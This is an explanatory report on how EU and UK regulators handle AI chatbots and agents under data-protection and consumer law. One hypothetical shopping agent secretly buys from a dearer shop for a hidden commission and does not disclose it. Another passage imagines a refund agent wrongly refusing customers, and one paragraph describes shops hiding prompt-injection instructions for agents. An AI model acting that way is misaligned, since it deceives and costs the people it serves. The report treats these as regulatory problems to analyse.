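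In April, the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return to Italy, and the service resumed on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of its training, added an age check for Italian users, and created a form that let Europeans, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI did not solve the accuracy problem. It said that correcting errors was technically impossible at that stage, and offered to delete the inaccurate information instead.

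Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, obtained changes from OpenAI in four weeks, although the company had no office in the EU. It did not issue a penalty until December 2024, when it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was, the company said, nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine, then annulled it in March 2026, three years after the original order. The annulment did not reverse the changes OpenAI had made in April 2023.

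The third order had less effect. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could often still use it, and anyone could download the model and run it elsewhere.

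OpenAI wanted to do business in Italy and negotiated, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. An emergency order works quickly when the company has business to lose in the country. Otherwise the authority depends on app stores and internet providers to enforce the order. The DPC lists DeepSeek among the companies it has supervised, so DeepSeek did not avoid European regulators altogether.

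The Garante was dealing with chatbots that produced text, and with the data used to build them. None of the three products was an agent at the time.

### Grok in the Irish High Court

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing of personal data when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It first used this power in August 2024 against X, which had been training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts since May. The setting that allowed this was on by default, and many users discovered it only in July. The DPC had been in talks with X for months and considered its safeguards insufficient.

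X agreed in court on 8 August, within days of the application, to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made that undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case without ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

Meta planned to do much the same thing with public posts on Facebook and Instagram that summer. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked it to wait, and Meta paused in June 2024, before training had begun. It returned with new documents in February 2025. The DPC reports that Meta followed its recommendations by giving users longer notice and an easier objection form, and by updating its measures for filtering the data and removing identifying details. Meta then went ahead. The DPC had similar concerns about X, but X's users got protection only after their posts had been in use for about three months.

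The court case left the legal question open, so the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. The Board replied in December 2024 that companies may be able to rely on legitimate interests to train a model, depending on the circumstances. It added that if a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority could even order the company to erase it. The opinion guides every authority in the EU, unlike an agreement with a single company.

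### Formal inquiries and fines

In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok. In an inquiry, the DPC gathers evidence, lets the company respond and shares a draft decision with the other authorities concerned. The final decision can include a fine and an order to change or stop the processing. Unlike the 2024 court case, the inquiry should settle whether X complied with the law.

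As of early December 2026, twenty months into its inquiry, the DPC does not appear to have announced a decision. That is not unusual for the DPC, whose inquiry into TikTok's transfers of user data to China began in September 2021 and ended in April 2025 with a €530 million fine.

In January 2026, users discovered that Grok could make sexualised images of real people, reportedly including minors, from ordinary photographs posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. The DPC opened a second Grok inquiry in February, and the informal request about Grok Bot followed in November. X has now faced a court application, two formal inquiries and an informal request in a little over two years. The court application and the 2025 inquiry both concerned training on public posts, so X's 2024 undertaking did not close the matter.

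Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies often appeal, so a fined company may not pay for some time. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the DPC's total fines at about €4.5 billion, of which it had collected barely €20 million by September 2026. The orders that accompany a fine may matter more to an AI company, especially if they affect a model it has already built, but the company can challenge those too.

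| Case | Tool | What happened, and how fast | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Talks | New notices and launch after five months | Agent |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | Talks | Less data used, with training planned eight months after first contact | Model training |
| Grok Bot, 2026 | Talks | X paused training at the DPC's request | Data collected by an agent |
| Private messages, 2026 | Talks | Companies dropped their plans within weeks | Data collected by agents |
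| Replika, 2023 | Emergency order | Immediate ban, then a fine after two years | Chatbot |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Emergency order | Service blocked in a day and changed in four weeks; later fine annulled | Chatbot and model training |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Emergency order | Ban two days after first questions; company denied EU law applied | Chatbot |
| Grok, 2024 | Court action | X stopped using the posts within days | Model training |
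| Grok, 2025 | Formal inquiry | No announced decision after twenty months | Model training |

### What is an informal commitment worth?

An informal commitment obtained before a company trains a model may protect people better than a large fine five years later, because there is no simple way to remove someone's private messages from a trained model. Informal talks also let a few officials deal with many products. The DPC could not have run 180 formal inquiries in five years, and without the talks most of those products would probably have reached Europeans without any regulator reviewing them. Companies may also show a supervisor more than they would show an investigator. OpenAI, for example, demonstrated its agent's inner workings on request.

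Critics say the regulator avoids the hard legal questions. After the DPC took X to court in 2024, Max Schrems of the campaign group noyb complained that, as he understood the hearing, the DPC had argued about safeguards and X's lack of cooperation but had not challenged the legality of the AI training itself. Noyb filed complaints in nine countries to force a decision on that question. The DPC's inquiry, opened eight months later, suggests that the undertaking had left something important undecided.

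Commitments are also hard to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has added a notice to its app, but they can't readily tell from a model's answers whether its training data included private emails. The DPC can demand documents and carry out audits, and it required both LinkedIn and Meta to report on their safeguards. It has promised to make sure companies keep the December commitments but hasn't said how. If it published the commitments, employees, researchers and competitors could at least compare them with what the companies do.

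The consequences of breaking a promise depend on who received it. X gave its 2024 undertaking to a court, and breaking such an undertaking can amount to contempt. Similarly, under EU competition law, the European Commission can publish a company's commitments, make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. The GDPR has no equivalent, so if one of the unnamed companies broke its promise, the DPC would still have to prove that the training broke the GDPR. The company would find it harder to plead ignorance, however, because the DPC has said that such training is unlawful.

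That statement has less force than a decision, which sets out facts and reasoning that other companies can follow and a court can test. A company that disagrees with an informal view has nothing obvious to appeal against, and its rivals have only a few sentences to guide them. Courts have sometimes supplied the missing reasoning. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta's training on public posts. The court refused, and although its view was only provisional, it gave reasons within weeks on a question that the DPC had spent months discussing privately with Meta.

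Talks probably succeed because companies know the regulator can act against them, rather than because of goodwill. Meta and OpenAI wanted to launch in the EU and knew that the DPC could delay them, and after August 2024 every company knew that the DPC was prepared to go to court. Talks work best when the regulator has formal powers and occasionally uses them. The DPC has shown that it will use its powers over model training. Neither the DPC nor the Garante has yet done so over agents in any of these cases, so companies that build agents have guidelines and a short statement to go by, but no decision that a court has tested.

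## Why was cross-border GDPR enforcement slow, and has it been repaired?

Large cross-border cases under the GDPR have often taken about three to five years to reach a decision, and the court cases that follow can take longer. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, one national authority leads each case, and most of the delay has come before that authority circulates a draft decision. The GDPR sets no deadline for this stage. The EU has now adopted a regulation that sets one, but it covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it will reduce the delay.

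### A complaint's route through the one-stop-shop

Suppose the man who emailed Ana about the flat in Madrid learns that the company behind her assistant has trained a model on his message. The company has its European headquarters in Dublin. He complains to the Spanish authority, the AEPD, because the GDPR lets people complain where they live.

The AEPD first has to work out whether the case is cross-border and which authority leads it. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the lead authority is in the country where the company has its main establishment, so Ireland's DPC would lead the case. The AEPD becomes a "concerned authority" and remains the man's point of contact. In 2025, authorities ran 1,173 procedures to identify lead and concerned authorities, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The GDPR sets no time limit for passing a complaint on, and countries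 have applied different rules about what a valid complaint must contain.

The DPC may then try to settle the complaint. If it opens an inquiry instead, the rounds of questions and answers with the company can last for years.

Article 60 requires the DPC to send a draft decision to the concerned authorities, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". An objection must dispute whether the company broke the GDPR, or whether the proposed measures comply with it, and must show that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights. If the DPC accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the other authorities have two more weeks to object. This worked in a 2025 case about Microsoft's refusal to give a suspended user their data, where one authority objected, the DPC agreed a new text with it, and the others accepted the result.

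If the DPC rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) under Article 65. The Board normally has one month to issue a binding decision and can take a second month in a complex case. The DPC then has a month to adopt its final decision. But the GDPR doesn't say how soon the DPC must refer the dispute, which can add further months of delay.

Under Article 66, the AEPD could order temporary measures in Spain for up to three months without waiting for the Irish regulator if it saw an urgent need to protect people. It could also ask the Board to require final measures, and the Board would have two weeks to answer.

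The company can appeal against the DPC's final decision in the Irish courts. If the Board has ruled on the case, the company can also challenge the Board's decision in the EU's General Court.

### Where three cases lost their time

| | WhatsApp's privacy information | Facebook's legal basis for advertising | TikTok's transfers to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Inquiry, December 2018 | Complaint, May 2018 | Inquiry, September 2021 |
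| Draft to other authorities | December 2020 | October 2021 | February 2025 |
| Board decision | July 2021 | December 2022 | None needed |
| Outcome | €225 million fine, September 2021 | €210 million fine, January 2023 | €530 million fine, April 2025 |
| Months before the draft | 24 | 41 | 41 |
| Months after the draft | 9 | 15 | 2 |

The WhatsApp inquiry examined whether the company told users and non-users clearly enough what it did with their data. Other authorities objected to the Irish draft decision. The Board found further breaches and told the DPC to reconsider its proposed fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

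WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case because the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and WhatsApp should challenge the final Irish decision in Ireland. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed on 10 February 2026. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) found that the Board's decision bound the DPC so completely that it affected WhatsApp directly. The court ruled that WhatsApp could sue and sent the case back to the General Court, so the EU courts had still not decided the substance of the challenge more than seven years after the inquiry began.

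The advertising case began with complaints from people in Belgium, Germany and Austria (McCann FitzGerald, *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*), made through noyb (Baker Botts, *EU Court Affirms Authority of EDPB*). Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users and that it therefore didn't need their consent. The DPC's draft decision accepted that Meta could in principle rely on the contract. The Board rejected this, and in January 2023 the DPC fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram.

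Meta then switched its legal basis to legitimate interests. Norway's authority, which takes part in the one-stop-shop although Norway is outside the EU, did not wait for a new Irish inquiry. In July 2023 it used Article 66 to ban the practice in Norway for three months, and then took the case to the Board. That autumn the Board instructed the DPC to impose final measures covering Meta's use of both contract and legitimate interests as legal bases. The complainants had waited almost five and a half years for a Europe-wide ban, but the stage after Norway acted took about four months.

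In the TikTok case, the other authorities agreed with the draft and the DPC adopted its decision about two months later, so almost all of the delay occurred in the Irish investigation. The DPC opened a second inquiry into part of the same subject in July 2025, after TikTok told it in April that it had stored a limited amount of European data on servers in China. TikTok had previously maintained that staff in China could only view the data remotely. The DPC inspected TikTok's offices in November. TikTok has appealed against the first decision, which also ordered it to suspend the transfers.

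In each of these cases, the investigation and draft took at least 70% of the time to a decision, although the later disputes between authorities attract more attention.

### What counts as a closed case

Ireland's cross-border record looks very different depending on what one counts. These figures for 2025 come from the Data Protection Commission's annual report:

| Irish cross-border work in 2025 | Total |
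|---|---|
| New complaints with the DPC as lead | 315 |
| Complaints concluded | 208 |
| Complaints settled amicably | 163 |
| Complaints rejected or dismissed | 34 |
| Decisions on individual complaints | 6 |
| Large inquiries concluded | 1 |
| Inquiries open at the end of the year | 53 |
| Fines imposed | €530 million |
| Fines collected | None |

The DPC concluded 43% more cross-border complaints than in 2024, but its backlog still grew because it received about a hundred more than it closed. Since May 2018 it has led on 1,927 complaints and concluded 1,519 (79%), leaving about 400 open.

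More than three quarters of the complaints concluded in 2025 ended in a settlement. A settlement may give the person what they wanted, such as a copy of their data or the deletion of an old account, but it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law or treats other people the same way. The man in Madrid might get his email deleted from the provider's records and never learn whether the provider was entitled to train on anyone's messages.

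Of the six decisions on individual complaints, four ended in reprimands, two found no breach, and none led to a fine. In one of the six, the telecoms company Cubic had mistaken a person's request to see their data for a request to delete it, and erased most of it. An authority in western Germany had sent that complaint to Dublin.

The only fine that the DPC collected in 2025 was €125,000 from a Dublin education body, in a purely domestic case.

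The EDPB counted 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024 according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report Recent Trends*. It also counted 572 final decisions under the one-stop-shop in 2025. These should not all be read as findings that a company broke the law, because the DPC also sends its settlements through the Article 60 procedure.

Critics and the DPC can therefore describe the same record in opposite ways. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The DPC prefers to count complaints, most of which it has concluded. An authority can close hundreds of cases about requests for personal data while its inquiries into business models stay open, and those inquiries matter more for an AI agent that handles millions of people's messages in the same way.

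### Which explanation fits the delays?

**Ireland is the lead regulator for too many large technology companies**, so its backlog delays cases across Europe. Two thirds of the cross-border complaints it leads on came through another country's authority. Its caseload also differs sharply from those of other countries. In 2025, Ireland imposed four fines totalling €531 million, while Slovakia imposed 542 totalling less than €0.5 million.

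Concentration explains why Irish delays affect everyone, but not why a single case takes so long. The DPC has been just as slow in cases where no other country had a say. It opened an inquiry in October 2019 into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore, and did not send the health service a draft decision until December 2025. Other countries' authorities have also taken years. The French authority took from November 2022 to December 2025 to fine the software company Mobius Solutions over a data breach, and a Finnish case about a bank's login system ran from 2022 to September 2025. The Board selected the French and Finnish cases for its annual report, so they don't establish an average, but three years is evidently not unusual for a contested GDPR case.

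A shortage of staff is a plausible cause of the delays, although the way the DPC sets its priorities could have the same effect. In the hospital case, the DPC finished its inquiry reports in March 2021, and the draft decision followed more than four and a half years later. The analysis probably didn't need all of that time, which suggests that files wait for someone to work on them. New cases of all kinds rose by 45% in 2025, and the DPC had 295 staff at the end of the year. Other European authorities also sent it 1,015 requests for assistance.

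**Different national procedures.** The GDPR gives every authority the same rules to enforce but leaves most of the procedure to national law. Countries differ on when a complaint is valid, what the complainant may see and when the company may respond. In Ireland's many-stage inquiries, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) may issue a statement of issues, then a preliminary draft for the company, and only later the draft that other authorities can formally object to. Those authorities may learn only after the investigation is over that the DPC investigated what they consider the wrong question. The law firm Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* attributes criticism of the one-stop-shop to delays and inconsistent national standards.

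Litigation by companies helps explain why fines remain unpaid and legal questions unsettled, but not why decisions took years, because the companies sued afterwards. The Board was a party to 15 court cases in 2025. Its annual report lists seven ongoing challenges by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok to its binding decisions, and the February 2026 ruling revived an eighth, which WhatsApp had brought in 2021.

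However, companies have begun to sue earlier. In 2018, a user asked Meta for information that its download tools didn't provide, and complained when Meta refused. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court that December. The risk of such a challenge also gives regulators a reason to work slowly and document everything.

The companies have a fair point about accountability. After the February 2026 ruling, WhatsApp called the Board an "unelected authority" whose decisions affect businesses and people across the EU, and said those affected should be able to challenge its decisions, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). A body that can decide the outcome of a €225 million case should have to defend its reasoning in court. The drawback is that a company may now fight two cases, one against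 the Board in Luxembourg and one against the DPC in Ireland.

### Was the Irish authority unwilling to enforce?

Noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties have long argued that enforcement is slow because of a lack of will. In 2023 the Council calculated that the Board had overruled three quarters of the DPC's decisions in major EU cases, each time in favour of tougher enforcement. Other data protection authorities have complained too. Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, told members of the European Parliament in 2021 that he had sent Ireland more than fifty complaints about WhatsApp and that it had closed none of them. By then the DPC had circulated its draft decision in the general WhatsApp inquiry, so it was working on the subject, though not necessarily on each complaint.

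The dispute over Meta's advertising escalated furthest. In its December 2022 decisions, the Board also ordered the DPC to investigate aspects of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that the Irish drafts had not examined, and to produce new drafts. The DPC sued the Board, arguing that Article 65 allowed the Board to correct what a draft contained but not to order a new investigation, and that the national authority should decide the scope of an inquiry, supervised by its own courts.

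The General Court of the European Union rejected this on 29 January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*. It held that an objection can concern something missing from a draft, because without an analysis nobody can know whether the company broke the law on that point. Scope is therefore part of the substance of a case, and the Board may order a lead authority to widen its inquiry but may not direct how the authority conducts it. The court also found that a case can go back from a dispute to an investigation.

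That ruling gives other authorities an effective check on a lead authority that investigates too narrowly. But it came more than two years after the Board's order, when the original complaints were nearly seven years old. A new investigation started that late can do little for the people who complained.

The DPC also has evidence on its side. It had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to enforce. It has also won some of these disputes, or at least seen its opponents drop them. Noyb sued it in the Irish High Court in 2023, alleging that it had failed to investigate further issues in the same Meta complaints. The DPC opposed the case on every ground, and in January 2025 noyb withdrew and the court directed noyb to contribute to the DPC's costs.

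Relations between the authorities have improved. The EDPB issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it takes as a sign of growing consensus. The TikTok case supports that view, since the other authorities accepted a very large fine and an order to suspend transfers. But the DPC concluded only one large cross-border inquiry in 2025, so the authorities had little to disagree about that year.

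The record up to 2022 shows that the lead authority read the law more favourably to companies than its peers did and preferred narrower inquiries, but not that it was unwilling to act at all. The slow TikTok inquiry ended in agreement and a heavy fine, and the hospital inquiry involved no technology giant, which suggests that workload and procedure were the more general causes of delay.

### What the new regulation changes

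The EU responded to slow cross-border enforcement with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, known as the GDPR Procedural Regulation. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027 (Pingen, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, 2026). The regulation sets a timetable for most of the cross-border procedure (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2025).

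If the man in Madrid complained just after that date, the AEPD would have six weeks to send his complaint to the DPC. The AEPD's finding that the complaint was admissible would bind the DPC, which would have six weeks from receipt to confirm that it was the lead authority. If the scope was clear, earlier decisions had dealt with similar issues and no other authority objected, the DPC could choose a simple procedure. It would then have 12 months to submit a draft decision.

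A dispute about training on private messages would probably be too novel for that. In an ordinary case, the DPC would have to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues within three months, covering the main facts, the legal questions and the proposed scope of the investigation. They would have four weeks to comment. If the authorities still disagreed about the scope of a complaint-based case, the DPC would have to ask the Board for an urgent decision on that point. The DPC would have 15 months to produce its draft decision, and could extend this once by up to 12 months if the case was exceptionally complex.

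Article 12 gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, although Pingen describes this as the period within which regular investigations should conclude. Any objections and dispute before the Board come after the draft. The regulation also limits the time for some of these steps. For example, the lead authority has three months after an objection period to revise its draft or refer the dispute. If everyone used the full time allowed in a disputed case, the man would wait about two and a quarter years for a decision, or three and a quarter with the extension. A second revised draft or an appeal would add to that.

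These limits are not very strict compared with the time the older cases took. The WhatsApp draft took 24 months and would have met the extended deadline. The Facebook and TikTok drafts would have missed it by roughly a year.

Article 14 expressly provides that a late decision remains valid. Otherwise, a company could escape a fine by dragging out the case. The deadlines are therefore enforced by weaker means. When someone claims in court that an authority failed to handle a complaint, the court must consider whether the authority missed a deadline. If the lead authority extends the deadline and then misses the extended date, another authority that has warned of a need to act may take temporary measures in its own country. It doesn't have to prove urgency, because the regulation presumes it.

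Under Article 12, this presumption applies only after an extension. If a lead authority simply lets the first 15 months pass, other authorities could still use Article 66, but they would have to show urgency themselves. The clock starts when the lead authority confirms its competence over a complaint. Article 12 sets no separate starting point for inquiries that an authority opens on its own initiative, as the DPC did with WhatsApp and TikTok, although the regulation covers those inquiries too.

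The regulation deals most directly with national procedure. It harmonises the test for a valid complaint and the right to be heard, and it moves arguments about scope from the end of the investigation to the beginning. If it had applied in 2018, the authorities might have settled what to investigate at Meta within the first year. Authorities that agreed on the scope earlier or stayed silent can no longer raise it at the draft stage, except in limited circumstances such as the discovery of significant new risks.

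The regulation does much less about the other causes of slow enforcement. Ireland will still lead inquiries into the same companies. The DPC gets no extra staff under the regulation, but it must handle added summaries, comment periods and a duty to share relevant information within a week. Companies can still sue. The preamble says they should preferably challenge procedural steps only together with the final decision, unless a step does irreversible harm, but no article requires this. A reluctant authority will find it harder to keep an inquiry narrow, but a timetable can't make it adopt a particular view of the law.

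The regulation may also increase the number of complaints that end without a finding. An authority can close a complaint about an individual right, such as access or deletion, once it has evidence that the company has stopped the alleged breach. The complainant then has four weeks to object. Matheson points out that Ireland's existing settlements require both sides to agree, whereas under the regulation the authority decides. Closing complaints this way could free up time for serious cases, but it puts the burden on the complainant to notice and object. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text may entrench old problems and create new ones.

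The new rules on cooperation and deadlines do little for cases already under way, because they exclude complaints lodged and inquiries opened before the April 2027 date. The DPC's inquiry into Grok's training data therefore continues without a deadline for its draft decision. The first ordinary complaints under the new rules should produce draft decisions by about autumn 2028, or autumn 2029 with extensions. The Board will also have to publish the average duration of cases, which would give critics and authorities a common figure for debating the speed of enforcement.

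### One lead country for an agent provider

With a lead authority, the provider of an AI agent can explain its system once, to officials who come to know it well, and doesn't face 30 incompatible sets of orders. The GDPR's history suggests that such a scheme needs a deadline for the lead authority's first draft decision, because the draft can take years and other authorities can't object until they see it. Other countries also need a way to trigger consequences without the lead authority's help if it misses the deadline.

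Early agreement on scope would matter even more for agents than for social networks. An inquiry into Ana's assistant could examine how the provider trains its models, what information the assistant stores, which outside services it calls or how it rejects applicants. If the Irish regulator investigated only the training, the AEPD should be able to object in the third month rather than the fortieth.

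Countries should also keep the power to act temporarily on their own territory. Norway's ban on Meta's advertising was limited and brief, but it forced a European decision within months. The same power could protect people from a harmful AI agent while the lead authority investigates. Several countries could impose conflicting orders on one service, but the two-week procedure before the Board is a reasonable way to resolve the conflict.

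One agent can still have several lead authorities. Under Article 56, the lead authority depends on where each company has its main establishment, so the DPC would lead on the provider in Dublin and the AEPD would handle the lettings company in Madrid. The ICO could open its own case about the London office, because the UK has left the one-stop-shop. A provider with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, as in Italy's 2023 case against OpenAI. European authorities now exchange information about such generative AI cases through a Board taskforce.

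A provider can also influence who supervises it by choosing where to put its European headquarters. The authority in that country takes the lead, provided that the headquarters really makes the decisions about data. If a scheme for agents copied this rule, the Irish DPC would probably again be the lead authority for many of the largest providers, and it began 2026 with 53 cross-border inquiries still open.

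## What can consumer authorities do when an agent misleads people or costs them money?

Consumer authorities can treat a business's AI agent as part of the business. If a shop's refund agent tells customers they can't return a faulty kettle, the shop has misled them, and in the UK the CMA can fine it without going to court. The law is much less settled when the agent works for the shopper. An agent that pays £430 for a washing machine on sale elsewhere for £400 costs its user £30, even though no human read a false advertisement or chose the wrong shop. No consumer authority appears to have completed a case about an agent's own conduct in either situation.

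### When a business uses an agent on its customers

Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, a business is responsible for what an agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, no matter who supplied the agent. The business may be able to recover its losses from the supplier, but only under the contract between them. The CMA therefore wants businesses to raise consumer law with a supplier before they buy an agent.

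The guidance has four steps: tell customers about the agent, train it to comply with the law, monitor it, and fix it quickly when it goes wrong. A business has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI only if knowing this might affect their decisions. It mustn't exaggerate what the AI can do. Training a refund agent means covering customers' statutory rights to return faulty goods and to change their minds, along with any longer returns period the shop promises.

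Regular reviews can miss an agent's mistakes. The CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly, but doesn't say how many they should check. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 refund requests a day and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 700 a week. A reviewer who reads 100 random exchanges from that week has about a 13% chance of seeing no wrong refusals. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner, but customers who believe the refusal have no reason to complain.

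The CMA asks for "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent decides correctly. It probably means regular review, which is all it asks for in its worked examples. Constant checking would remove much of the point of using an agent. The CMA sets no deadline for fixing a fault, but says speed matters most when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

None of the four steps is itself a law. A business can break the law by misleading its customers despite careful training, because the CMA doesn't generally have to prove intent or carelessness to show that a commercial practice was misleading.

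The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but it must first send the company a provisional finding and hear its response. The company can challenge the fine in the High Court. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), reads the guidance as confirming that these powers cover an agent's conduct in the same way as a human's. The CMA opened its first cases under these powers in November 2025, against eight companies, over fees and sales pressure on ordinary websites.

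### The Air Canada ruling

Two years before the CMA's guidance, a Canadian tribunal dealt with the defence that the software was to blame. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction within the week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still wouldn't pay.

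In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the difference between the price paid for the two flights and the bereavement fare, C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

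Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and no regulator was involved. The chatbot only produced text, and Moffatt did the booking. The claim succeeded because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its system thoroughly might have defeated the same claim.

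The tribunal and the CMA also reached the same result by different reasoning. The tribunal treated the chatbot as a page of the website, while the CMA treats an agent as a member of staff. An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee does something wholly unconnected with the job. If companies could use that argument, they would raise it whenever an agent did something unforeseen. The website comparison leaves less room for it, since a company can hardly claim that its own web page acted independently.

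### When the shopper's own agent picks the dearer shop

Gareth tells his shopping agent to buy a particular washing machine wherever it is cheapest, for up to £450. Two shops stock it, and both pay commission to the company that provides the agent.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Price to Gareth | £400.00 | £430.00 |
| Commission rate | 1% | 8% |
| Commission to the agent's provider | £4.00 | £34.40 |
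| What the shop keeps | £396.00 | £395.60 |

The agent buys from Shop B and doesn't mention the commission. Gareth pays £30 more than he needed to, and the provider earns £30.40 more. Shop B keeps slightly less than Shop A would have kept, so practically all of Gareth's loss goes to the company whose agent was supposed to save him money. He is unlikely to notice, because the machine works and cost less than his limit. If the same thing happened to 200,000 buyers, they might lose £6 million in total without any of them complaining.

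Shop B has not misled Gareth, because it quoted its true price and has no duty to tell him about a cheaper rival. The provider is the obvious target, because it took an instruction to find the lowest price and hid its reason for doing something else. In its guidance, the CMA gives a similar example of a deal comparison service that uses an agent. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, a research paper published the same day, the CMA lists hidden incentives among the risks of a shopping and finance agent, and says that steering people against their economic interests is "likely to be unlawful".

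However, misleading someone by leaving out information generally breaks UK or EU law only if the omission is likely to change a decision the average consumer makes about a transaction. Gareth made no decision about Shop B, so an authority would have to rely on an earlier decision, such as signing up for the agent or letting it shop unsupervised. This reading seems reasonable because the law defines these decisions broadly, but no court has yet had to apply it to an agent.

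Proof becomes harder if Gareth gives a vaguer instruction, such as "find me a good washing machine for under £450". The provider could then defend nearly any choice, for example because the machine is quieter or has a longer guarantee. There may also be no written instruction to favour high commissions, since an agent trained to increase revenue could acquire that preference without one. An authority would need to compare thousands of purchases, or repeat the same request with different commissions and see whether the choice changed.

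Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, won a similar case against the hotel comparison site Trivago. Trivago advertised that it helped people find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid per click. In about two thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. The ACCC started the case in 2018. The Federal Court heard expert evidence on how the algorithm worked, ruled against Trivago in 2020, and ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in 2022. Unlike Trivago's users, who could see the other offers on the screen, Gareth sees only a receipt.

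The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a theory that could also help. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026), the FTC's July 2026 draft policy statement says that steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can be deceptive. The reason is that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer they can. The FTC (2026) aimed the draft at undisclosed ideological objectives and at state laws it thinks would require them. But a provider that sells an agent as a way to find the best deal makes a similar promise, and a hidden commission breaks that promise at least as clearly as a hidden political preference would.

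### Rules written for human attention

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a hidden commission, but it relies on the consumer reading the notice. EU law bans search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, but it isn't clear that the ban covers an agent that buys something without showing any results. A provider could also disclose the commission too early to help Gareth, by putting "we may earn commission" in the terms he accepted when he signed up, months before he needed a washing machine.

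Rules about where a notice appears have a similar weakness. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires most businesses that set individual prices using personal data to say so clearly near the price. A human shopper may notice this and look elsewhere. An agent can read the notice wherever it appears, but Gareth learns of it only if his agent tells him.

Individual pricing could become a bigger problem with agents. Gareth's agent has a record that he will pay up to £450. If the agent or its provider reveals that limit, a shop can quote him £449 and someone else £400. *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, from the campaign group Consumer Federation of America, calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing". The phrase describes an opportunity rather than a documented practice, but shops do have an incentive to take it.

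Some familiar sales tricks may work less well on agents. A countdown clock that pressures a person may not affect software, and an agent can add up all the charges before it compares totals. But shops could use new tricks such as prompt injection, for instance by hiding instructions on a page for agents to prefer their product. No consumer would see those instructions, so it is unclear how the average-consumer test would apply. An authority could argue that the shop deceived the consumer through the consumer's own tool, which is a sensible but untested argument.

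Fraudsters can mislead an agent without using hidden instructions. CBS News, in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), reported before Black Friday that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers to sites that scammers had created with AI. The agent's provider does not intend to mislead anyone, and the scammer may be beyond any authority's reach.

Approval before payment is the most common safeguard. The CMA's research paper suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and an alert before irreversible ones. *AI shopping tools add another privacy check for Finger Lakes holiday shoppers* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1, reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, told shoppers in November 2026 to set spending caps, turn on order approval where the tool offers it, and compare prices for themselves.

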